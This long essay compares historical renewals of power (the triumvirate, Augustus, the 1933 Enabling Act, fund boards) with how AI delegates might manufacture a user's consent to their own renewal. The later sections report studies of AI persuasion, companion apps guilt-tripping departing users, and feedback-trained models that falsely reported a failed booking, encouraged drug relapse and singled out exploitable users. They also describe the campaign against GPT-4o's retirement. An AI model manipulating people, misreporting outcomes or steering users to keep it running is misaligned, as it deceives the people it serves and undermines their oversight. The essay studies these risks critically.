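In November 43 BC, the year after Julius Caesar's murder, his supporters Mark Antony and Lepidus and his adopted son Octavian, later Augustus, marched into Rome with their legions. Appian, in his second-century AD history *Civil Wars*, describes an assembly that met among armed men. A tribune proposed a law giving the three the power of consuls for five years, and the assembly passed it with no time to consider it. That night the triumvirs published a list of 130 men whom anyone could kill for a reward, and they soon added 150 more. Appian also reports that their private pact let them name the city's yearly magistrates for all five years in advance.

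The triumvirs' term expired at the end of 38 BC, and nobody had renewed it. According to *Octavian's Status in 32 B.C.* (Benario, 1975), they kept using their powers without legal sanction, and nobody could have challenged them because they controlled all the empire's armies.

Some months later Antony and Octavian met near Tarentum in southern Italy. Antony had 300 ships that were expensive to keep, and he needed Italian soldiers for a war against the Parthians. Octavian was preparing to fight Sextus Pompeius, who held Sicily. According to Appian, Antony handed over 120 ships, Octavian promised 20,000 legionaries, and they renewed the triumvirate for five years "without again asking the people".

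The legal form of this renewal is uncertain. In another work, which Benario quotes, Appian writes that the people did ratify the second term. Both statements could be true if the two men agreed on the renewal first and got a law passed afterwards, but no other evidence of such a law survives. Benario thinks the triumvirs backdated the new term to the start of 37 BC to give legal cover to what they had done since the first term expired.

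An alliance's delegates could likewise keep bargaining in January without consent, then win a renewal in March that is backdated to 1 January. Tenants would be approving deals they had never seen. To prevent this, a renewal should take effect only from the day a tenant gives it.

The triumvirate's second term expired at the end of 33 BC, by Benario's dating. The partners had fallen out by then and nobody renewed the triumvirate again, but Octavian kept his army. By custom, a Roman commander outside the city stayed in command until a successor arrived, and Benario argues that a tribune's veto could easily have stopped the senate from naming one.

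Some historians go further and hold that the triumvirs could lawfully keep the office itself until they chose to resign. Frolov (2024) disagrees in *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae*. He points out that only the holder's goodwill would then limit the office, whereas the Romans thought a time limit distinguished a consul from a king.

The custom about commanders made sense, because somebody has to lead the army until a successor takes over. But it lets a holder who can block the successor stay past the end date. A clause under which the alliance's negotiator "continues until the members appoint another" would have the same flaw, because tenants who only wanted to stop would first have to agree on a replacement.

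### Augustus and the ten-year habit

Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC and had no rival left. Four years later he offered to give up his powers, and he ended up with command of the more important provinces for ten years. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written more than two centuries later, Octavian set the limit to avoid looking like a monarch and promised to return the provinces sooner if he pacified them sooner. Dio also says that Octavian gave the senate the weaker, peaceful provinces and kept the powerful ones, claiming that they were insecure. Octavian was therefore the judge of whether the reason for his power still held, though he did hand back Cyprus and southern Gaul in 22 BC.

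Augustus extended his term by five years in 18 BC and again in 13 BC, and then by ten years in 8 BC, AD 3 and AD 13. He died in AD 14 with about nine years still to run. Cassius Dio writes in one place that the first five-year extension "was voted to him" and in another that Augustus "added five years to his own term". If both descriptions fit the same event, the vote can't have decided much. Dio explains that Augustus controlled the money and commanded the soldiers.

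Later emperors took power for life, but they still held a celebration every ten years as if renewing it. Dio says the custom continued in his own day.

Augustus also shaped what Romans remembered. A study by Frédéric Hurlet, introduced by Pina Polo (2020) in *The Triumviral Period*, finds that once in power, Augustus amplified the fear felt in Rome during the triumvirate to contrast it with the calm his own regime had brought. He had caused much of that fear himself, as one of the three men who published the death lists. An alliance could likewise remind tenants every December of a terrible year for rents without mentioning that its own failed boycott had made that year worse.

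### A parliament emptied before the vote

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The act changed the constitution, so it needed a two-thirds majority. It got 444 votes to 94, with 109 deputies absent, including all the Communists, whom the government had arrested or driven into hiding. It would have passed even if every absent deputy had voted no, with 444 of 647 votes, or 68.6%. But the cabinet needed votes from other parties, and stormtroopers filled the building while those parties decided how to vote.

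The Act contained several safeguards. It was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the existing one. The cabinet's laws could depart from the constitution but could not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states (*Gesetz zur Behebung der Not von Volk und Reich*, Reichsgesetzblatt, 1933). Hitler assured the deputies that he would use the power only in an emergency. *Verlängerung des „Ermächtigungsgesetzes“*, a commentary in an online collection of German historical documents, notes that he and his cabinet in fact governed almost entirely alone.

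None of the Enabling Act's safeguards worked. In June 1933 Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of Hitler's main coalition partner, left the cabinet, but the government kept using the Act. In July the cabinet made the Nazi Party the only legal party, and in February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat. Voters were offered a single list in the elections of November 1933 and March 1936, and officially 98.8% voted for it in 1936. The parliament that would decide whether to renew the Act now consisted of people who owed their seats to Hitler.

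The Reichstag met on 30 January 1937, two months before the Enabling Act would have expired. Durlacher Tagblatt's *Friede und Freiheit für Deutschland* (1937), a local newspaper report, describes the session. Hermann Göring, who presided, told the 741 deputies that the people took their unshakeable loyalty to Hitler for granted. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, called renewal a duty of gratitude and said the government needed the Act's powers to carry out its new Four-Year Plan. The deputies then passed the motion unanimously by rising from their seats.

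Hitler spoke about the four years only after the vote. He said he had asked the German people for them as a time of trial and judgement, and he left it mainly to the press and propaganda to list his achievements. We can't tell from this newspaper report what the deputies thought, because the regime controlled the newspapers, but it is good evidence of how the regime wanted a renewal to look.

The Reichstag extended the Act again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler made it permanent by decree. Until then the government had kept to the legal form, setting end dates and holding a vote before each one.

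### Fund managers and their boards

American mutual funds follow a renewal rule about as strict as any an alliance could adopt. A fund pools investors' money and hires a company, its adviser, to invest it. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the first contract may last up to two years. After that it lapses unless the fund's directors or shareholders approve it at least once a year, and a majority of the independent directors must also agree. The directors must ask for the information they need, and the adviser must supply it. The fund can also end the contract at any time, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice.

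Yet fund boards very rarely dismiss an adviser. The investor Warren Buffett complained in his 2002 letter to shareholders that directors of thousands of funds rehired the same management company every year, however badly it had performed, though they considered other managers when investing their own money.

The adviser has several advantages that don't depend on threats. It usually sets up the fund, picks the first directors and runs its daily business, and the fund may have no employees of its own. A board that refused to renew the contract would have to find a replacement quickly or leave the investors' money without a manager. A well-documented renewal also protects the adviser in court. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), a case about excessive fees, the Supreme Court held that judges should give considerable weight to a decision by well-informed, independent directors.

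When that case was in a lower court, two judges disagreed about how much investors need such protection. Frank Easterbrook thought competition kept fees in check because investors can take their money elsewhere. Richard Posner pointed out that the adviser charged its own funds more than twice what it charged independent ones. Posner's comparison is more worrying for tenants, because it suggests that the right to refuse lowers the price only for clients who might really use it.

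One provision of the 1940 Act does work. If someone buys control of a fund's adviser, the adviser's contract ends automatically and the fund's shareholders must approve a new one, so buyers routinely ask for a vote. A regulator or a court can enforce this rule. The Enabling Act had a similar clause about a change of government, but it achieved nothing because no independent body in Germany could declare that its condition had been met. A rule that requires reconsent when an alliance's operator replaces its model would therefore need an outside enforcer.

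### Six methods

The four cases show six ways of securing a renewal. The last column is an inference about how an alliance might use each one.

| Method | A fact that shows it | What an alliance might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who votes | Hitler's cabinet banned every other party before the Reichstag voted in 1937 | Have a committee picked by the operator renew for everyone |
| Controlling what voters know | Fund directors depend heavily on the adviser's own reports | Write the only report on what it achieved |
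| Making lapse costly before the date | A fund may have no staff who could take over from the adviser | Let the tenants' own delegates fall out of use |
| Tying renewal to something voters need | The triumvirs renewed their office in the same bargain as the ships and soldiers | Put the renewal and a rent discount on one form |
| Setting the timing and wording | The deputies voted before Hitler gave his account, on a motion presented as a duty of gratitude | Ask in November, before the year's results are out |
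| Turning renewal into routine | Emperors celebrated a ten-year renewal that no longer decided anything | Reduce the decision to one tap on a familiar notice |

Tarentum fits the fourth method only partly, because the people who needed something were the triumvirs themselves. The bargain helped them agree with each other but gave ordinary Romans nothing. Frick's appeal to the Four-Year Plan and the attempt to tie Section 702 to a voting bill are closer to what an alliance would do to its tenants.

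The methods also differ in how much they affect the result. Once the cabinet had decided who sat in the Reichstag, Frick's speech could not have changed the outcome. The subtler methods matter where voters are free to refuse, so the fund boards are the best guide to them. If each tenant renews only for herself, an alliance can choose who votes only by recruiting people who rarely object, and it would otherwise have to rely on the other five methods.

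Holders of fixed-term power can also become hard to replace without planning to. A fund has no reason to pay for a second team that does nothing, so after ten years its current adviser may be the only one who knows how to run it. Tenants could become equally dependent on their delegates without anyone deceiving them. This is another reason to test the delegates from time to time, for instance by having each one negotiate a small matter alone.

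### What an unbroken record shows

People may also renew an arrangement because it serves them well. Appian describes the massacres of 43 BC in horrifying detail, but he credits them with bringing about the "well-ordered condition" of his own time. Benario thinks Octavian (later Augustus) became enormously more popular after he relieved Italy of the fear of famine by defeating Sextus Pompeius. After decades of civil war, many Romans may have wanted Augustus to stay, and he might easily have won a free vote in 18 BC. If so, his renewals were not strictly manufactured, because people would have granted them anyway. But Appian and Dio both lived under emperors, and Pina Polo warns that Augustus's long rule let him rewrite the history of how he came to power.

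The fund industry defends its renewal of advisers in a similar way. Most investors choose a fund because of the adviser, the company that manages it, so a board that replaced the adviser would give them something they had not picked. Boards can also use the yearly review to press for lower fees, and a count of renewals does not distinguish a renewal on better terms from one that nobody thought about.

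A count of successive renewals can prove little about whether an alliance manipulates its members. Suppose that one alliance in five does so, and that an alliance has just won ten yearly renewals in a row. If each year's result is independent, the chance that this alliance is a manipulator depends on how often manipulative and non-manipulative alliances each win renewal.

| Honest alliances win | Manipulative alliances win | Chance of manipulation after ten renewals |
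|---|---|---|
| 99% of votes | 95% of votes | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 20% |
| 95% | 99% | 27% |

The long record is mildly reassuring in the first row and mildly alarming in the last, so a tenant who doesn't know which row describes her city learns almost nothing from the ten renewals alone. She would learn more from how the alliance obtained them, including who could vote and who wrote the report the voters read.

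## Could AI agents manufacture their principals' consent?

An alliance that can't choose its voters would have to influence them, mostly through ordinary conversation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a few minutes of text from a language model can change what people think and do, although most of the change in opinion fades within a year. None of these experiments had an AI agent argue for its own renewal, so applying them to a tenant and her delegate takes some guesswork.

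### How much can one conversation change?

The largest experiments measured political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. The model argued for one side of a political issue, and people rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after. The leading models raised the average rating by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

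The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Prompting them to provide facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Giving them information about the person's views and background added only 0.43 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten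 them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to the speed of a human typist and limited its messages to about 50 words, down from an average of 294.

The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. A tenant who discusses the alliance's December report with her delegate would have similar trouble judging its claims. The delegate could answer each of her doubts with a dozen figures, and she would have little idea which were right.

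When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that a persuasive conversation in February would have little effect on a vote in December, and that one in the last week of December would have much more. But a delegate may talk to its tenant all year, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

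Renewal also requires the principal to act, and what changes someone's opinion may not get her to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, which was so effective at changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

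That last result matters because delegates could save an alliance by raising turnout, without changing anyone's mind. In the earlier example, 700 of the alliance's 1,000 tenants supported it, but only 420 voted yes, short of a majority of all members. If conversations with delegates raised turnout among supporters by 20 points, 560 would vote yes and the alliance would survive.

Those renewals would be genuine, because the tenants wanted to stay. But the delegates would have no reason to remind the 300 tenants who wanted to leave. If 180 of them voted no without a reminder, the result would show 76% support when the true figure was 70%.

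Flattery seems to work differently from argument. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 616 people talked aloud about feminism with a model that argued for it, argued against it or took no side. The model flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with any change in their opinions. That is reassuring for political questions, but less so when a tenant has to decide whether to keep her delegate, because her experience of the delegate is part of what she is judging. Even the version that took no side moved people towards feminism, so a model can influence opinions without anyone telling it to.

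People can learn to resist AI persuasion to some extent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training, which cut the odds that an AI would then persuade them by 42%. That would lower a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 37%, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a simple warning before the conversation helps. In one of its studies, some participants were also told what the model was trying to achieve. The equivalent for a tenant would be a notice that the alliance benefits if she renews.

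### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the character had not yet told them. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

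They then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read an exchange that ended with one of these replies (the neutral one was worded slightly differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra time in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
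|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that dropped every tactic its customers resented would still have the most effective one. Curiosity rather than enjoyment explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages in the other groups. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

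A tenant who tells her delegate that she doesn't want to renew is also saying goodbye, but the comparison is limited in two ways. Staying in a chat for another minute commits her to much less than renewing for a year. And delaying her helps the alliance only under automatic renewal. Under a sunset clause, the alliance needs her to act, not just keep talking. Getting her to act is closer to what happened in the petition experiments, which also produced large effects.

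### Influence that nobody intends

The manipulative replies are not proof that anyone at those companies wrote or requested them, because a model can learn such behaviour from its training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with small language models that their developers had already trained to be safe. Other models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained each model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

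Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model told the user that a trip had been booked when the booking tool had failed. In another, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to go back to drugs, because they rated encouragement highly. When only 2% of the users would reward such replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

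In an alliance of 1,000 tenants, 2% would be 20 people. Someone who interviewed 50 members at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting none of those 20.

Williams and colleagues also let some of the models write out their reasoning, and the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. So a delegate trained this way might give no sign, even in its own notes, that it was working to get renewed.

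Those users were simulated, but a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that "aimed to please the user", according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for people's well-being, treats such failures as predictable. It argues that if raters reward affirmation, a model learns to confuse supporting someone with agreeing with them.

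Users' approval also shaped the model outside training. OpenAI tests promising updates on a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. According to The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, users came back more often to one candidate for the April update. The team responsible for the model's tone had found this candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

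The same thing could happen to an alliance whose operator is perfectly honest. Suppose the operator tries ten versions of its delegate and keeps the one with the highest renewal rate. The versions differ in how well they bargain and in how strongly they sway the tenants' judgement, and both affect renewals. If the two vary independently and follow a bell curve, the share of the improvement that comes from influence is on average

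σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₕ²)

Here σₘ is the standard deviation in renewal rate between versions due to their influence, and σₕ is the standard deviation due to their bargaining. If σₘ is 2 percentage points and σₕ is 1, picking the best of ten versions raises the renewal rate by about 3.4 points, and 80% of that comes from influence. The operator sees only that more tenants renewed, and may well conclude that the service has improved.

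Bargaining skill would plausibly matter less than influence here. People in Anthropic's marketplace experiment did not notice when a weaker model got them worse deals. If tenants can't see how well a delegate bargains, they can't base its renewal on that, but they can still renew it because it is pleasant to talk to or wrote an encouraging report.

Renewal rates still have some use as a measure, though. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defends the company's attention to whether users return by saying that people come back to something useful. That is often true, especially when people can judge the product for themselves. Companies also don't always act on the incentive to keep users. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Flourish never pleaded with its users to stay, though Flourish had no advertisements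 or paid extras at the time and so had less to gain from keeping people in the chat.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's two retirements of GPT-4o are the closest thing to a test of how people treat an AI system that is due to be shut down. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Users campaigned on social media under the tag #keep4o, and the movement issued a press release calling the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

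One reading is that these users knew what they wanted. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and when GPT-5 replaced it, they could compare the two directly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, 28% the lack of an equivalent, and 29% users' rights. (A post could count in two categories.) OpenAI accepted part of this case, saying that some paying users had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped later models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o.

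Alternatively, the product may have created the attachment that kept people loyal to it. In Wu's data, the most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship with the model, cited in 37% of the posts that gave a reason. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, twice the share that described depending on it for practical tasks. One user called the model "my everything". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after the removal, suggests that attachment could become strong enough to make changing a model politically infeasible.

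The posts don't show which reading is right, because someone who had sensibly concluded that GPT-4o was the best model for her might write the same thing as someone it had flattered into loyalty. The dates help a little, since the notoriously flattering update lasted only a few days, so most people must have become attached to the ordinary version. But OpenAI's usual tests also measured which versions people liked and used, so some of the ordinary version's warmth may have survived because it brought people back.

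Attachment alone isn't evidence of manipulation. People grow fond of a doctor who has treated them well for years, and few would call their loyalty fake. To test whether the wish to keep GPT-4o was manufactured, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who had used a less flattering model for just as long. Even if her attachment was manufactured, a tenant who relies on her delegate for company would be hurt by a lapse.

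The campaigners were also a small and self-selected group. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share applied to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions, it would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's data. The 0.1% figure may also leave out people who liked the model but did not pay for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

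The users had no vote. OpenAI decided, and it reversed itself in 2025 but not in 2026. In an alliance with a sunset clause, the people attached to a delegate would themselves decide whether to keep it. A devoted minority could prolong only its own membership, unless a majority vote binds everyone.

One finding in Lai's data is encouraging for rules that ask people first. Posts that complained of losing their choice were nearly twice as likely to mention rights as other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), so part of the anger may have been about how OpenAI ended access. A tenant who turned down a renewal herself would have less reason to feel that someone took her delegate away.

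### What an alliance would add

All of this evidence comes from single products or from one model talking to one person. An alliance would differ in ways that could strengthen its influence, but what follows is inference.

The alliance would know a great deal about each member, but this may not help it persuade them much, since personal information added less than half a point in the political experiments. Experience with many people could help more. In one of those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. If 1,000 delegates each spoke to their tenants once a week, the alliance would have 52,000 conversations after a year. It would learn from them more slowly than the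 researchers did, because they measured opinions after every conversation, while the alliance would find out only in December who had renewed.

Each tenant would also hear the case for renewal from an agent she already trusts. The persuaders in the debating experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage might not hold against people the audience knows. In an alliance, the familiar party would be the AI. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that a short acquaintance makes little difference, though a year might make more. A long relationship could also help the tenant because, unlike a stranger in an experiment, a delegate that promised lower rents in March has to explain her rent in October.

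An alliance could influence what its members believe about one another, which the seller of a single product usually has less reason to do. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 tenants will renew whatever happens, 300 will leave, and the other 300 will renew only if they expect at least 600 members to remain. If the delegates tell those 300 that most tenants are staying, the alliance will have 700 members. If they say that most are leaving, it will have 400. Either forecast comes true because the tenants believed it, so checking the delegates' statements afterwards would reveal nothing false. It would also be hard to say whether the extra 300 renewals were manufactured, since those tenants got the large alliance they wanted.

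Finally, a tenant might have nobody outside the alliance to ask. In politics, a voter who hears a misleading claim has some chance of hearing the other side's answer. A tenant's own delegate belongs to the alliance, and her neighbours may be repeating what their delegates told them. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and she starts with no idea whether renewing is a good idea. If three independent advisers all recommend it, the odds that they are right are

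4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

If all three got their view from the same report, the odds are still only 4 to 1, but she would feel that she had heard three separate opinions.

How serious this is depends partly on who pays the delegates. If the alliance's operator also runs them, every delegate has a reason to favour renewal. If each tenant hires her own delegate from a competing company, that company might gain by telling her when the alliance is a bad deal. But the alliance might also pay that company a fee for every tenant it brings in, and her delegate would then share the alliance's interest in renewal.

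## How could real consent be told from manufactured consent?

A tenant who renews in December because her delegate gave her an accurate account of her rent has clearly consented. If the delegate invented the figures, her renewal means much less. The case is harder if the delegate told no lies and made no threats, but talked to her every evening for a year and became her closest confidant, and she renews because she would miss it. Some philosophers judge such cases only by what a person knows and how freely she chooses, while others also ask how she came to want what she chose.

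### Is it enough to be informed and uncoerced?

The best-known standard comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that, during the twentieth century, informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent essential in research. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out three conditions: a person must be capable of deciding for herself, consent voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising.

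These conditions already rule out much manufactured consent. An invented forecast leaves the tenant misinformed, and a threat to tell her landlord the most she could pay makes her choice involuntary. If she didn't understand that the alliance may concede on her rent in exchange for work on a neighbour's boiler, she hasn't validly consented to that trade. But the tenant with the confidant seems to meet all three conditions.

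In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that such conditions can miss something. He thinks that consent matters because it lets people shape their own lives, and that people sometimes sincerely accept their own oppression. He argues that a preference is less autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it, especially if the injustice was serious or did much to produce the preference. An injustice that was only incidental to the preference doesn't make it less autonomous. For example, if a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim comes to love playing, that love isn't suspect.

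A delegate is supposed to act for its tenant, so making her dependent in order to keep its mandate is arguably an injustice against her. Her wish to renew would then not be fully autonomous. But if a dishonest alliance happens to introduce her to her neighbours and she stays for their company, the dishonesty is incidental to her wish to stay, just as the kidnapping was.

Pettigrew (2024) points out in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that Enoch's view gives such choices less than the usual protection against interference. An uncomfortable consequence is that a regulator might cancel a renewal the tenant still sincerely wants. Enoch himself distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final word, and a regulator who overruled the tenant would take the final word away from her.

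Richard Pettigrew thinks the decisive question is how an injustice produced the preference. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), he describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unfair pressure from a partner and from society. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, because the new preference came from paying close attention to parenthood itself. He contrasts Holt with a patient who accepts dangerous surgery because everyone around her has always taught her that only productive lives have value. She may be free to think for herself, but she has no access to other ways of thinking.

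A tenant may come to value her alliance by attending its meetings and watching it bargain, even if someone pushed her into joining. Her renewal is weaker evidence of real consent if everything she knows about life outside the alliance comes from its agents.

### What judges ask about influence

English judges have long faced the same problem in disputes over gifts and loans. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a group of cases in which wives had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls wrote that courts examine "how the intention was produced", a phrase dating from 1807. Undue influence can arise without a threat, when one person trusts another to look after her affairs and he puts his own interests first.

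A person who alleges undue influence must normally prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her finances and that the transaction calls for an explanation, a court will usually infer undue influence unless the other party can explain the transaction. The worse the deal is for her, the better the explanation has to be. Lord Nicholls noted that if the transaction didn't have to call for an explanation, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be suspect.

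This test is attractive for alliances because it can be applied without knowing what the tenant is thinking, although extending it to software is an inference. The tenant meets the trust requirement because she trusts her delegate with her housing. An ordinary one-year renewal needs no special explanation, but a renewal that let the alliance commit her for ten years would need one. So would a 95% renewal rate among tenants whose rents had risen faster than everyone else's.

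### Why persuasion need not spoil a renewal

Lord Nicholls also observed that people try to influence one another all the time. An alliance often knows more than anyone else about what it has done, so a rule that discounted every renewal it had influenced would discount renewals based on true and relevant facts.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle close to such a rule. As Aytac (2022) explains it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power should not be produced by that power. The principle suits a state that runs the schools and newspapers, but it is too strict for an alliance that a tenant can easily leave, because such an alliance has little coercive power. It would fit better if landlords refused to deal with anyone outside the alliance.

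Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which a person doesn't notice and couldn't easily detect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition for AI systems that covertly steer people towards a hidden objective. This definition covers a delegate that quietly works to get renewed, but not guilt trips or nagging, which are usually obvious to the person subjected to them. A notice that the alliance benefits from renewal would therefore expose a hidden motive but would not stop a delegate from pleading with its tenant.

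An alliance can also mislead with true statements. If it had won 30 disputes and lost 20, it could report only the wins, and the tenant would overestimate the alliance.

The European Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act permits "lawful persuasion" that is transparent and respects people's autonomy, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Act bans certain manipulative techniques even where nobody meant to manipulate, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, which is useful for delegates that pick up manipulative habits in training. But the ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, and paying slightly too much rent for another year might not count as significant harm.

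### What a renewal vote can reveal

Whether a tenant's consent is valid is a separate question from whether the alliance is good for her. She has the right to knowingly renew a mediocre alliance, and a manipulated vote may renew an excellent one. But a vote can also be evidence that an alliance is good, because tenants know things about their own lives that nobody else does.

Suppose that an alliance is as likely as not to serve its members well, and that a fair vote renews 90% of good alliances and 30% of bad ones. These figures are hypothetical, as are all the others for the tenants in this section. After a renewal, the chance that the alliance is good is

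(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If manipulation gets 95% of alliances renewed whether they are good or bad, the chance that a renewed alliance is good stays at 50%, so the tenants learn nothing from the vote.

| Hypothetical vote | Good alliances renewed | Bad alliances renewed | Chance that a renewed alliance is good | Chance that a rejected alliance is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
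| Every vote is fair | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Every alliance manipulates | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Half of each kind manipulate | 92.5% | 62.5% | 60% | 17% |
| Only bad alliances manipulate | 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

The last row is the most troubling. If honest alliances leave their members alone and bad ones don't, a renewal is very weak evidence that an alliance is bad, and most alliances that lapse are good.

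The result depends on the ratio between the two renewal rates, here 90% for good alliances and 30% for bad ones. A safeguard makes the vote more informative only if it cuts the renewal rate of bad alliances by a larger proportion than that of good ones. If a rule cut the rates to 45% and 15%, a renewed alliance would still have a 75% chance of being good, but 55% of good alliances would lapse.

### Who writes the question, and who may campaign?

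An independent body could run the vote, as a state commission does for Wisconsin's unions. It would write the question, keep the list of members, send out the ballots and count the votes.

The wording matters because people respond to how a choice is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Before the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, Britain's Electoral Commission objected that the proposed yes-or-no question mentioned only remaining. The final question named both options.

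An independent body could also test the wording of the question by asking half the tenants whether the alliance should continue and the other half whether it should end. If 70% of the first half chose to continue but only 62% of the second half did, about eight points would come from the wording.

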